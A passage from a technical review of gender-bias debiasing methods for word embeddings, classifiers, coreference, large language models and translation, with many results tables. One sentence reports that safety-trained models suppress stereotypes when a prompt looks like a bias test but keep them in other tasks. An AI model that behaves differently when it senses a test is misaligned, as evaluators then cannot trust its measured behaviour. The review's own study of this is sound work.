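| Correlation with neighbours' gender, GloVe | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.715 |

The RBF kernel roughly matched the linear version, while the Laplace kernel did clearly worse on GloVe. Vargas and Cotterell take this as support for a flat subspace, but the results seem to support a narrower conclusion. A non-linear classifier was still right at least 70 percent of the time after the best treatment, so neither version captured all the gender information. Both versions also defined gender using the same ten word pairs, so a kernel will probably miss the same stereotypes as the linear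 version if they aren't reflected in differences like the one between "she" and "he". *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) raises a similar concern that the experiment extends a method whose effectiveness was already in doubt.

### Double-Hard Debias and word frequency

Wang and colleagues suspected that hard debiasing finds the wrong direction, because word vectors also reflect how common a word is. To test this, they added extra copies of sentences containing "boy" to a corpus and retrained GloVe. The difference between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other gender differences also shifted. The same happened with "daughter".

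Their method, Double-Hard Debias, therefore removes one more direction before the usual one:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word and find the principal components of the embedding, the directions in which the words vary most.
2. For each candidate component, remove it, apply hard debiasing, and cluster the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words.
3. Keep the component whose removal makes the clusters match gender least.
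4. Remove that component from all the vectors, then apply hard debiasing.

The chosen component was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec. These are the clustering results for the 1,000 most biased words of each gender, where 50 percent would be chance:

| Embedding | Untreated | Hard-debiased | Double-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Word2vec | 99.3% | 79.8% | 56.7% |

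The algorithm chose the component by its score on almost the same test that shows this apparently large improvement. It did not use WEAT to make the choice, and the two methods have similar WEAT scores on GloVe. The effect size for career and family was 1.81 before treatment, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias.

The role of frequency is also uncertain. Changing how often "boy" occurs affects the gender direction, but step 3 doesn't check whether the chosen component tracks frequency. The component may instead be another direction that separates the two groups.

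### What linear guarantees leave out

After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3 percent, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer on the same vectors. It recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. They had expected something like this, since INLP protects only against linear classifiers.

Unlike the neural network, their other non-linear classifier, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel like the one Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. If they had tried only that classifier, the gender information would have seemed to be gone. The failure of one non-linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that another will fail. Like the neural network's result, the correlation of 0.734 with neighbours' gender suggests that gender information remains, since counting a word's neighbours is also a non-linear way of reading its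 vector.

Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, found the same weakness in BERT. They put occupations into neutral sentences and trained programs to predict, from the sentence vectors alone, how stereotypically male or female people had rated each occupation. The table gives each program's error as a percentage of the error from always guessing the average rating, so 100 percent would mean that it recovered nothing:

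| BERT fine-tuned to judge | Linear, before | Linear, after INLP | Neural network, before | Neural network, after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 34% | 83% | 16% | 30% |
| Sentiment | 24% | 78% | 13% | 6% |

INLP hid most of the stereotype from the linear program, but the neural network still recovered most of it. On the sentiment model, the neural network did better after INLP than before. Its grammar result varied widely over five runs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the contrast with the linear program is clear.

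A second gap is that the guarantee may not cover words with a moderate gender lean. INLP learned only from words that leaned strongly or hardly at all, and Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the method assumes new data resemble the training data.

The averages for female-leaning and male-leaning words can match over a whole vocabulary but differ within part of it. Suppose female-leaning occupations average +1 on some axis and male-leaning ones −1, and the signs are reversed for an equal number of hobbies. Both overall averages are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a program that handles only occupations could use that axis to infer gender. For tasks with known groups, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest training each round's classifier on a single group, such as one profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also requires erasure to hold within each group, not just overall.

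### Can non-linear erasure finish the job?

Belrose and colleagues deliberately limited their method to linear erasure. They conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted in the vectors, and removing it would be at least as hard as decoding it. They also note that earlier methods fitted to one kernel often failed against other kernels.

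Some newer methods nevertheless erase much of the remaining gender information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects vectors into a space with fewer dimensions, chosen to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. On GloVe, some settings reduced the accuracy of non-linear gender classifiers to near chance. Erasure was stronger when the method kept fewer dimensions, which suggests that stronger erasure also removes other information.

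Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much useful information is lost as a concept is erased. Their method, Obliviator, erases the concept gradually, which let them track the loss along the way. It kept more useful information than earlier methods did for the same amount of erasure, and vectors from more capable models lost less. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output may not have the same number of dimensions as its input, in which case the vectors wouldn't fit into an existing program without further changes. The MANCE method limits the damage by keeping edited vectors close to ones that the model would naturally produce.

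An older approach trains the embedding against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict gender from the embedding. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, reduced clustering accuracy to 66 percent this way, but with only 1,312 words, all from the text of *Metamorphosis*. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), adversarial erasure is often incomplete, and non-linear methods generally have offered only limited guarantees. The paper proposes learning a representation that is statistically independent of the concept but can be combined with it to reconstruct the original vector.

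These results make it hard to argue that non-linear erasure is impossible in practice. But the gender labels partly reflect subject matter, so erasing all the gender information would also erase some information about subject matter. If the vectors for "breastfeeding" and "training camp" keep enough meaning to be useful, a good classifier can probably guess which gender each one originally leaned toward.

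### When erasure removes too much

INLP can remove useful information, as its effect on first names shows. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "robert" were "richard", "william" and "james" before INLP, but afterwards the nearest was "pattinson", the surname of an actor. The neighbours of "sophia" changed from "anna" and "lydia" to "hagia", as in the Istanbul landmark. The vectors no longer mainly reflect the words' use as names for men or women. That may be what someone screening CVs wants, but a program that has to work out whom "she" refers to could need the lost information.

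*OSCaR* warns about weakening the link between "pregnant" and "mother", and it measures a similar loss for "matriarch" and "woman". A program based on GloVe assigned a 97 percent probability to "a matriarch sold a watch" implying "a woman sold a watch". After projection, the probability fell to 16 percent, and the program's most probable answer was that neither sentence implies or contradicts the other.

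Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, argue that if the gender direction also carries other meaning, projection deletes that meaning too. They train a network to split each vector into a gender part and a meaning part. For a neutral word, the network flips the gender part to create an opposite-gender version, and the new vector is the midpoint between the two versions. Words such as "queen" keep their gender.

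OSCaR instead tries to separate gender from occupation without deleting either. It finds one direction for gender and another for occupations, then works only in the plane that contains both. If the directions are 80 degrees apart, it turns the occupation direction by 10 degrees to make them perpendicular. A word on the gender direction doesn't move, and a word halfway between the two turns by 5 degrees. All the other dimensions stay the same, and no list of exceptions is necessary. (This follows the description of the method. The account of the experiments swaps the roles of the two directions.)

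To compare the methods, the researchers trained programs to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "the woman bought a bagel", so any other answer suggests a stereotype. "The lady bought a bagel", however, does imply the second sentence and contradicts the same sentence with "man". The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GloVe vectors:

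| Treatment | Stereotype questions (neither) | Valid gender (implies) | Valid gender (contradicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| Projection of every word | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| Hard debiasing | 32.7 | 89.1 | 75.2 |
| INLP | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 |

INLP reduced stereotypes the most but also did the most damage to valid gender information. OSCaR beat both simple projection and hard debiasing in all three columns, so its more selective approach helps. But it still lost 13 points on contradictions and removed far fewer stereotypes than INLP.

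The researchers also measured how strongly male and female first names were associated with words such as "man" and "woman". The effect size was 1.87 originally, 1.54 after OSCaR, 0.87 after INLP and 0.82 after hard debiasing. Hard debiasing preserved the gender of "he" and "she" well because its word lists protect them (1.67, compared with 1.85 originally). Only some names are on those lists, and nobody could list every word whose gender might be needed.

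## Does debiasing the vectors make the program built on them fairer?

Most of the tests described so far measure intrinsic bias, meaning stereotyped associations in the vectors. Extrinsic bias is bias in what a finished program does, such as a CV screener wrongly rejecting more qualified women than qualified men. Only extrinsic bias affects people directly, so the practical case for debiasing vectors assumes that reducing intrinsic bias also reduces extrinsic bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier research confirming this when they wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

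Debiasing the vectors may not make the program fairer, for several reasons. The program also learns from its own training data, and if few of the surgeons there are women, it can learn that "she" makes "surgeon" less likely, even if the vector for "surgeon" is neutral. It can also infer gender from words that debiasing deliberately leaves alone, such as "she" and "mother", or from neutral words that still cluster by the gender they were associated with before debiasing. The stereotype measured in the vectors may also differ from the one that affects the program's decisions.

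Experiments on single tasks gave conflicting answers. Hard debiasing made one program more biased and another much less so.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested the 2016 method on 397,340 online biographies. Each biography is labeled with one of 28 occupations and the person's gender, male or female. The program had to predict the occupation from the text. It looked up a GloVe vector for each word, used a neural network to combine these into one vector for the biography, and chose an occupation based on that vector. The researchers kept the GloVe vectors fixed during training.

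Their main measure of fairness was the true positive rate gap. For each occupation it is

gap = | share of its women whom the program classifies correctly − share of its men whom it classifies correctly |

If the program recognises 70 percent of female surgeons and 80 percent of male ones, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. The researchers averaged this gap over all 28 occupations. A gap of zero means the program recognises the same share of female and male surgeons, even if it finds different numbers of each.

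They compared four versions:

- ordinary GloVe vectors
- ordinary vectors with explicitly gendered words, such as pronouns, scrubbed from the text
- hard-debiased vectors
- "strongly debiased" vectors, which result from the same method with no exceptions, so that even "he" and "she" lose their gender

They then froze each trained program and taught a second classifier to guess the person's gender from the program's vector for the biography.

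| Version | Occupation correct | Average gap | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing increased the gap by 31 percent. (The paper's text puts the increase at 20 percent, which doesn't match its own figures.)

Prost and colleagues suspected that the method had given the program a clearer signal of gender. To check, they projected every word in a biography onto the gender direction and took the average. With ordinary GloVe vectors, men's biographies averaged −0.166 and women's −0.138, and the two groups overlapped heavily. About 95 percent of the words were neutral, and their small, varied gender components masked the few words that reliably indicated gender. When they averaged only the gender-specific words, the two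 groups separated clearly.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose two biographies have 20 words each, one of which is a pronoun with a component of 0.5 for "she" or −0.5 for "he". The other 19 words average −0.20 in the woman's biography and −0.12 in the man's:

| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's biography | (19 × −0.20 + 0.5) / 20 = −0.165 | 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 |
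| Man's biography | (19 × −0.12 − 0.5) / 20 = −0.139 | −0.5 / 20 = −0.025 |

Before debiasing, the woman's biography looks more masculine than the other. After debiasing, the neutral words contribute nothing, and the sign is correct.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A neural network doesn't have to average the words it reads, and this one could already pick out pronouns well enough to reveal gender 86 percent of the time. Debiasing raised that by only two percentage points, which seems small next to the change in the gap. The paper gives a single figure for each version, with no range over repeated training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

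Strong debiasing, by contrast, reduced the gap about as much as scrubbing did. Accuracy barely fell, because the program still had a word in every position. The second classifier still identified gender correctly 66 percent of the time, but most of that could come from the occupation, which the program's vector has to contain. In this collection, guessing the more common gender in each occupation would be right about 63 percent of the time.

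The gap was smallest when both steps of the method were used. Projection alone, applied to every word, gave a gap of 0.103, which was larger than with no treatment. "She" and "he" still differ in other directions after projection, so the program can still tell them apart. Equalising alone gave 0.080, and the two steps together gave 0.069. Vargas and Cotterell had found no benefit from equalising when they measured bias with WEAT, so an engineer relying on that intrinsic test would have dropped the step that reduced the gap most here.

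The fix suits this task because a program doesn't need a person's gender to recognise an accountant. Strong debiasing gives "he" and "she" identical vectors, which would be a serious problem for a program that has to translate them.

### Working out whom a pronoun refers to

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built a test for it called WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. If "she" replaces "he", the pronoun still refers to the physician, but this contradicts the stereotype. The test measures bias as the gap between a program's F-scores on the two kinds of sentence.

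The program in the main experiment used GloVe vectors and was trained on OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated texts. Over 80 percent of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. The researchers therefore made a second copy of the training data in which "he" became "she", "mother" became "father" and so on, and trained the program on both copies. They first replaced names with codes such as "E1", since a name like John would still reveal gender.

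These are the results on the harder sentences, which can't be solved by grammar alone:

| Treatment | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Names replaced | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| Names replaced, hard-debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
| Names replaced, gender-swapped data | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

(The paper prints the second gap as 21.3, but its two scores differ by 22.3.)

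Once the names were removed, debiased vectors alone closed about two thirds of the remaining gap, and swapped data alone closed about three quarters. Together they nearly eliminated it. The program's score on ordinary OntoNotes texts fell only from 67.7 to 66.3. It did worse on stereotypical sentences and better on anti-stereotypical ones, as one would expect if it had stopped using a cue that is wrong as often as it is right.

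Debiased vectors also work without the other two treatments, though less well. In the GN-GloVe study, Zhao and colleagues measured a gap of 30.2 with GloVe, 15.7 with hard-debiased GloVe and 20.5 with GN-GloVe, or 16.1 with its gender coordinate deleted. Wang and colleagues measured 19.7 with hard-debiased GloVe and 7.7 with Double-Hard Debias. The two teams' results for hard-debiased GloVe differ by four points, so small differences between methods mean little.

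Hard debiasing helps with WinoBias sentences but not with biographies, probably because the harmful information is in a different place in each. The program gets a WinoBias sentence wrong when it matches "she" with an occupation whose vector leans female, and hard debiasing removes that lean. In a biography, the harmful cue is the word "she" itself, which hard debiasing preserves.

### Bias without any gendered words

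A program may also infer gender from neutral words alone. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* tests for this with sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." "They" always refers to the second person mentioned, and stereotypes associate the adjective with women. A biased program identifies that person correctly more often when the person is a nurse than when the person is a doctor.

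The experiments used a newer coreference program that combines GloVe with contextual vectors. Only the GloVe part received any debiasing. The table gives the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences:

| GloVe vectors | WinoBias | WinoBias, swapped data | No gendered words | No gendered words, swapped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard-debiased | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
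| INLP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Hard debiasing did well on WinoBias even though the contextual vectors still contained gender. On sentences without gendered words, it barely helped, and combining it with swapped data made the gap much larger. GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate did best on these sentences with swapped data (2.4), but no better than ordinary GloVe with unswapped data (18.3). These results are too erratic to rank the methods with confidence.

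INLP cut the association between the adjectives and female-stereotyped occupations by about 73 percent, more than any other method in the study. The program using its vectors should therefore have been the least likely to connect "beautiful" with "nurse", yet the gap rose from 17.4 to 22.4. The untreated contextual vectors may have restored the association.

*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) found that contextual vectors are harder to neutralise. In a coreference program built on these vectors, gender-swapped data reduced the bias to a negligible level, but neutralising the vectors helped only when the sentence contained other strong clues to the answer.

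### Do intrinsic and extrinsic bias rise and fall together?

Single experiments can't show whether a lower intrinsic bias score usually means a fairer program. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore trained hundreds of models on word2vec and fastText embeddings with different amounts of bias. The models performed either coreference resolution in English or hate speech detection in English or Spanish.

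The researchers varied the bias by altering either the text or the vectors. In the text, they removed some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce the bias, or some anti-stereotypical ones to increase it. In the finished vectors, they moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart to reduce the bias, or closer together to increase it. For each embedding, they calculated WEAT scores for the career, maths and science stereotypes in English, trained a program on the fixed vectors, and measured how differently it treated the two groups. For hate speech detection, both kinds of mistake matter, since false alarms censor harmless posts and misses let abuse through.

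If WEAT predicted unfairness, the two measures should have risen together in every case. These are the results for gender:

| Task | Relationship between WEAT and the program's bias |
|---|---|
| Coreference, English | Moderate positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech, English | None overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish | No positive correlation, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText |

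The researchers found no overall relationship between WEAT and unfairness in English hate speech detection, but the results for recall, the share of hateful tweets that the program catches, depended on what they had altered. WEAT and unfairness rose together when the researchers had altered the vectors, but moved in opposite directions when they had altered the text. The researchers also found no general relationship in a separate test of bias against migrants in Spanish. They concluded that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, and that engineers should test the finished program.

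The researchers left out hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. They expected these methods to change WEAT scores but not the program's behaviour, because the methods hardly change which words are neighbours. The WinoBias results contradict that expectation for coreference. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting WEAT scores, but it doesn't show that hard debiasing has no effect on the program.

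Its tests were also poorly matched, as Katô and Miyao (2024) point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. The WEAT word lists cover maths and the arts or careers and families, while WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and added word lists taken from the test data. The correlation between WEAT and bias in coreference was 0.83 to 0.91 with the matched lists and −0.22 to 0.11 with the original ones.

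The researchers used the same lists to alter the embeddings and to measure them. The low figures therefore also show that reducing one stereotype in the vectors does little to reduce a different one in the program.

Even with matched lists, the measure didn't work for hate speech, where the gender correlations were between −0.14 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias, much like WEAT, directly tests which occupation goes with which pronoun, while a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 10 points in the F-score, so an engineer can use a matched intrinsic test to detect a fall in bias but not to confirm that none remains.

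### What happens inside a model trained on debiased data?

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied the relationship in reverse by reducing the bias in a program's training data and then looking for changes in its vectors. Their main model was RoBERTa, a contextual model similar to BERT, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on the occupation and coreference tasks.

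They measured intrinsic bias by compression. If a classifier can easily learn to predict gender from the vectors, recording everyone's gender takes fewer bits, so high compression means that gender is easy to extract. To test whether a reduction in bias was more than superficial, they froze all of the fine-tuned model except its last layer, which makes the decision, and retrained that layer on the original biased data.

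The table shows the occupation results. The bias score is the correlation between an occupation's true positive rate gap and its percentage of women, so zero would mean that the program's mistakes don't follow the stereotype:

| Training data | Compression | Bias score | Bias score after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gendered words and names removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
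| Extra copies added until genders balance | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Examples removed until genders balance | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Removing examples reduced the bias score most, but nearly all of the bias returned when the researchers trained the last layer on the original data. The model's vectors had hardly changed, so the last layer must have accounted for most of the reduction. The researchers confirmed this by training only a last layer on balanced data, without changing RoBERTa itself. The bias score was 0.15, even though gender was easier to extract from the unchanged RoBERTa than from any of the fine-tuned versions.

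The result for coreference was more encouraging. Training on gender-swapped data reduced the gap from 6.6 to 2.3 points, and the gap was still only 3.7 points after retraining on the original data. In this case, training on the swapped data seems to have changed the vectors themselves, which is consistent with the fall in compression.

Compression seems to solve only part of the problem that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found with WEAT. For coreference, compression accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the gap, compared with 25 percent for a contextual version of WEAT. For occupations, compression accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in the bias score in the table, and contextual WEAT for 4 percent. Compression's figure rose to 30 percent after the researchers retrained the last layer.

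Part of this success depended on using the same texts for both measurements. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the occupation analysis but measured compression on WinoBias sentences, and the relationship disappeared, at 2.5 percent. Compression is useful for checking whether a particular program's fairness is superficial, but it doesn't give a general bias score that predicts how a model will behave on a new task.

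### Large language models: expressed and encoded bias

Current language models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list, and their developers usually reduce bias by training them to give better answers. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) studied whether this training also changes the gender associations inside the models. They tested small open versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and most of their detailed figures are for Llama.

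1. They gave each model neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and collected 60 continuations for each of 14 professions. They did the same for sports, and for topics with no obvious link to gender, such as diseases.
2. A larger model labelled the person in each continuation female, male or neutral. A profession's score is the number of female continuations minus the number of male ones, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1.
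3. They found a gender direction at each layer from pairs such as "woman" and "man", and projected the model's internal vector for the same opening onto it.
4. They fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias, then repeated the measurements.

Fine-tuning changed Llama's score for "electrician" from −0.90 to −0.17. Inside the model, the spread between female-leaning and male-leaning professions shrank only slightly and stayed larger than random directions would give. Instructing the model to describe people according to outdated gender roles restored the stereotypes to about their original strength.

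The model's response to that instruction is weak evidence of hidden bias, since it was only doing as asked, and a model can contain information about past beliefs without being biased itself. The story results are more worrying, because the fine-tuned model was as biased as before when the researchers asked for bedtime stories about people in these professions without mentioning gender roles. For short English-learning texts, by contrast, fine-tuning cut the average bias from 0.28 to 0.08. Another 2026 study, *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, also found that none of its methods controlled gender well in stories about people's working days.

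Unlike Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020), Bouchouchi and colleagues (2026) found a strong correlation between encoded and expressed bias, which they attribute to measuring both with identical prompts. But the 2020 study compared many embeddings, while the 2026 study compared professions within a single model, Llama. The professions Llama encodes as most female are also the ones it most often writes about as women, and this order largely survived fine-tuning. That doesn't mean reducing one kind of bias reduces the other by a similar amount, and in this experiment expressed bias fell far more than encoded bias.

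The researchers also tested whether the internal associations cause the bias. While the model was writing, they projected the gender direction out of every vector at every layer, using the same formula as hard debiasing. Llama's average bias for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about the level that fine-tuning achieved. When the fine-tuned model was given the instruction about gender roles, projection reduced its bias from 0.39 to 0.11. Projection may work better here than in static vectors because it acts at every layer, making it harder for later layers to restore what was removed earlier. The researchers didn't measure whether the model could still follow gender stated in a text, which strong erasure had impaired in static vectors.

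Other recent work also suggests that fairness training is often specific to the situation. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety-trained models suppress stereotypes when a prompt looks like a bias test but keep them in other tasks. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models guessed a person's gender after reading a sentence. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 to 34.8 percent when the sentence merely placed something stereotypically feminine in the same scene.

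### Should one change the representation or the decision?

The main argument for changing the representation is that one treatment could serve many programs. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) supports this. After bias in a model was reduced once, some of the benefit carried over when the model was fine-tuned for new tasks with no further precautions. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) adds the condition that the treated part of the model must influence the behaviour in question. In the language model it studied, changing the bias in the input embeddings also changed the bias in later tasks.

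But later training can undo or bypass the debiasing. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that fine-tuning partly overwrites a model's original biases, and that debiasing its vectors beforehand did little to reduce harm in the final task. If so, bias is best addressed while the program is learning its task. Results from biographies and coreference mostly support this, since balanced or gender-swapped data worked at least as well as debiased vectors.

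Working on the decision also has drawbacks. Engineers have to repeat it for every task, and they need test data that show whom each text is about. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say such data are scarce. The improvement may also disappear when someone reuses the model with a new last layer. This matters most for general-purpose language models, whose developers can't test every use in advance.

Making a model ignore a group can also backfire, at least for race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 with and without alignment training. The training greatly reduced openly biased answers but made the model more likely to associate "black" with guilt and weapons in indirect tests. The researchers attribute this to the trained model treating an ambiguous "black" as a colour, not a race, so that its safeguards don't apply.

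For a program with one job, such as sorting biographies, the evidence better supports correcting the training data and measuring the errors for women and men directly. Debiased vectors are easy to add, but they improved results on WinoBias and worsened them on the biographies, so only a test of the finished program can show whether they help.

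## Why does a translation model need gender information?

Unlike a program that sorts biographies by occupation, a translation model needs different vectors for "he" and "she", because many languages require it to mark a gender that English expresses only in a pronoun. Debiasing the model therefore means removing its guesses about gender while keeping the gender information in the source text.

### Stated gender, open gender and stereotypes

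*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses an example that can be shortened to "The doctor asked the nurse to help her." "Doctor" and "nurse" each have a single form in English, but Spanish has "el doctor" and "la doctora" for a doctor and "el enfermero" and "la enfermera" for a nurse. German also has two forms for a doctor, "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin". "Her" refers to the doctor, since English would use "herself" for the nurse, so a correct Spanish translation begins with "La doctora". A biased system writes "el doctor" and "la enfermera", which wrongly makes the doctor male.

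The choice also affects other words. As *FairTranslate* (2025) explains for French, articles, adjectives and some verb forms have to agree with the noun.

A source sentence can leave a translator in three situations:

- The sentence states the gender, through a pronoun or a word such as "king", and it fits the stereotype, as in "the nurse finished her shift".
- The sentence leaves the gender open, as it does for the nurse in the example. Either Spanish form is then correct.
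- The sentence states a gender that contradicts the stereotype, as it does for the doctor.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) calls stated gender "factual" and argues that a fair model must keep it. A language model should be about equally likely to continue "The salesperson laughed because" with "he" or "she", but much more likely to continue "The king laughed because" with "he" than with "she".

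Suppose an engineer deletes all gender from the English vectors, so that "he" and "she" become identical, as do "his" and "her". The model couldn't distinguish "the doctor finished his shift" from "the doctor finished her shift". It would translate both the same way, and one translation would be wrong. On a test made up of such pairs, it couldn't get more than half the sentences right. Even in an easy case like "the nurse finished her shift", it would have no evidence from the pronoun that the nurse is a woman.

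Without gender information, a translation model would probably choose the masculine most of the time. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in English test sentences and had language models translate them into Italian. Llama 2 used a masculine form for 85 percent of the people whose gender could be detected in the output, and a version tuned for translation did so for 75 percent.

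Removing only the stereotypes is hard because information about stereotypes overlaps with information about factual gender. In one version of Llama 2, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while stereotypes were spread over hundreds. Their method spares some of the dimensions that carry factual gender, but in each layer they edited, it still removed 54 to 69 percent of the covariance with factual gender, along with about 99 percent of the covariance with stereotypes.

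### The parts of a translation model

The translation models in most debiasing experiments have two halves, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. They work roughly like this:

1. A tokeniser splits the source sentence into subword tokens. Frequent words usually stay whole, while rare ones become several pieces.
2. The encoder's input table supplies a vector for each token.
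3. The encoder's layers mix these vectors through self-attention. Each token's new vector includes a weighted sum of information from the other tokens, so the vector for "doctor" can absorb information from "her".
4. The decoder writes one token at a time. Its own input table supplies vectors for the tokens it has already written. Self-attention mixes these, and cross-attention adds information from the encoder.
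5. The decoder's output table holds a vector for every token it could write next. The inner product of each one with the decoder's current vector gives that token's score, and a higher score makes the token more likely.

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) identifies the three tables as possible places to apply a method such as hard debiasing (2016). In theory, the encoder's input table suits hard debiasing best. Neutralising "doctor" there removes the stereotype, while "her" keeps its gender and can pass it on to "doctor" in the layers above.

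Changing the output table is riskier. Suppose the decoder's current vector is (2, 1), and the output vectors are (1, 0.5) for "la" and (−1, 0.5) for "el". The scores are 2.5 for "la" and −1.5 for "el", so the model writes "la". If debiasing removes the first axis from the output table, both scores become 0.5. The decoder's vector still encodes that the doctor is a woman, but this no longer affects the choice of article.

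Hard debiasing is difficult to apply to subword tokens in any of the embedding tables because it works from lists of whole words. If the tokeniser splits "hairdresser" into "hair", "dress" and "er", the word has no row of its own. Neutralising "er" would also change every other word that contains this piece, and the stereotype may only arise when the model's layers combine the three pieces.

### How gender reaches the output

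Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, traced gender through a model that translates from French to English. They used 3,394 sentences of the form "la boulangère a terminé son travail" ("the baker has finished her work"). The French "son" means both "his" and "her", so the model has to get the gender from the subject. It can do so by two routes:

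- Cross-attention can bring it directly from the French sentence.
- Self-attention in the decoder can take it from the English words already written. "Actress" states the gender itself, while the vector for "baker" may contain gender that cross-attention supplied earlier.

To find where the information was available, the researchers first trained linear classifiers to predict the subject's gender from the vector of one other token. Average accuracy was 74 percent after the first encoder layer and 88 percent after the last, compared with about 50 percent for chance. Even with the full stop's vector, accuracy rose from 60 to 86 percent. The encoder had spread the subject's gender over the whole sentence, so neutralising a word's row in the input table can't keep gender out of that word's later vectors.

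Replacing "le" or "la" with "chaque" ("each"), which has the same form for both genders, reduced accuracy by up to about 20 points. Adding an adjective that shows gender raised accuracy to 97–100 percent in the last layer. Each additional gender marker seems to strengthen the signal.

A classifier can find information that the model itself doesn't use, however. To measure use, the researchers compared the translation model with a language model that saw only the English words so far, such as "The baker has finished". These are the average probabilities of the next word when both the French article and the noun show gender:

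| | "his" | "her" |
|---|---|---|
| English words only | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| With a masculine French subject | 0.589 | 0.037 |
| With a feminine French subject | 0.278 | 0.216 |

The feminine subject made "her" about ten times as likely, so the model did use the source. But it also raised the probability of "his", presumably because "son" has to be translated as some possessive. The English words alone favoured "his" by about seven to one, and the French sentence only reduced this to 1.3 to one. The model's final choice was right for about 77 percent of these masculine subjects and 33 percent of the feminine ones.

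The researchers trace part of this to training, where "his" was twice as common as "her". A model that already gives "his" a high probability makes small errors on masculine examples, so these do little to train it to use the French subject. Feminine examples produced larger corrections, especially in the encoder, but were less common. Adding a penalty for wrong possessives raised accuracy for feminine subjects by only two to three points, so weak corrections are probably not the whole explanation.

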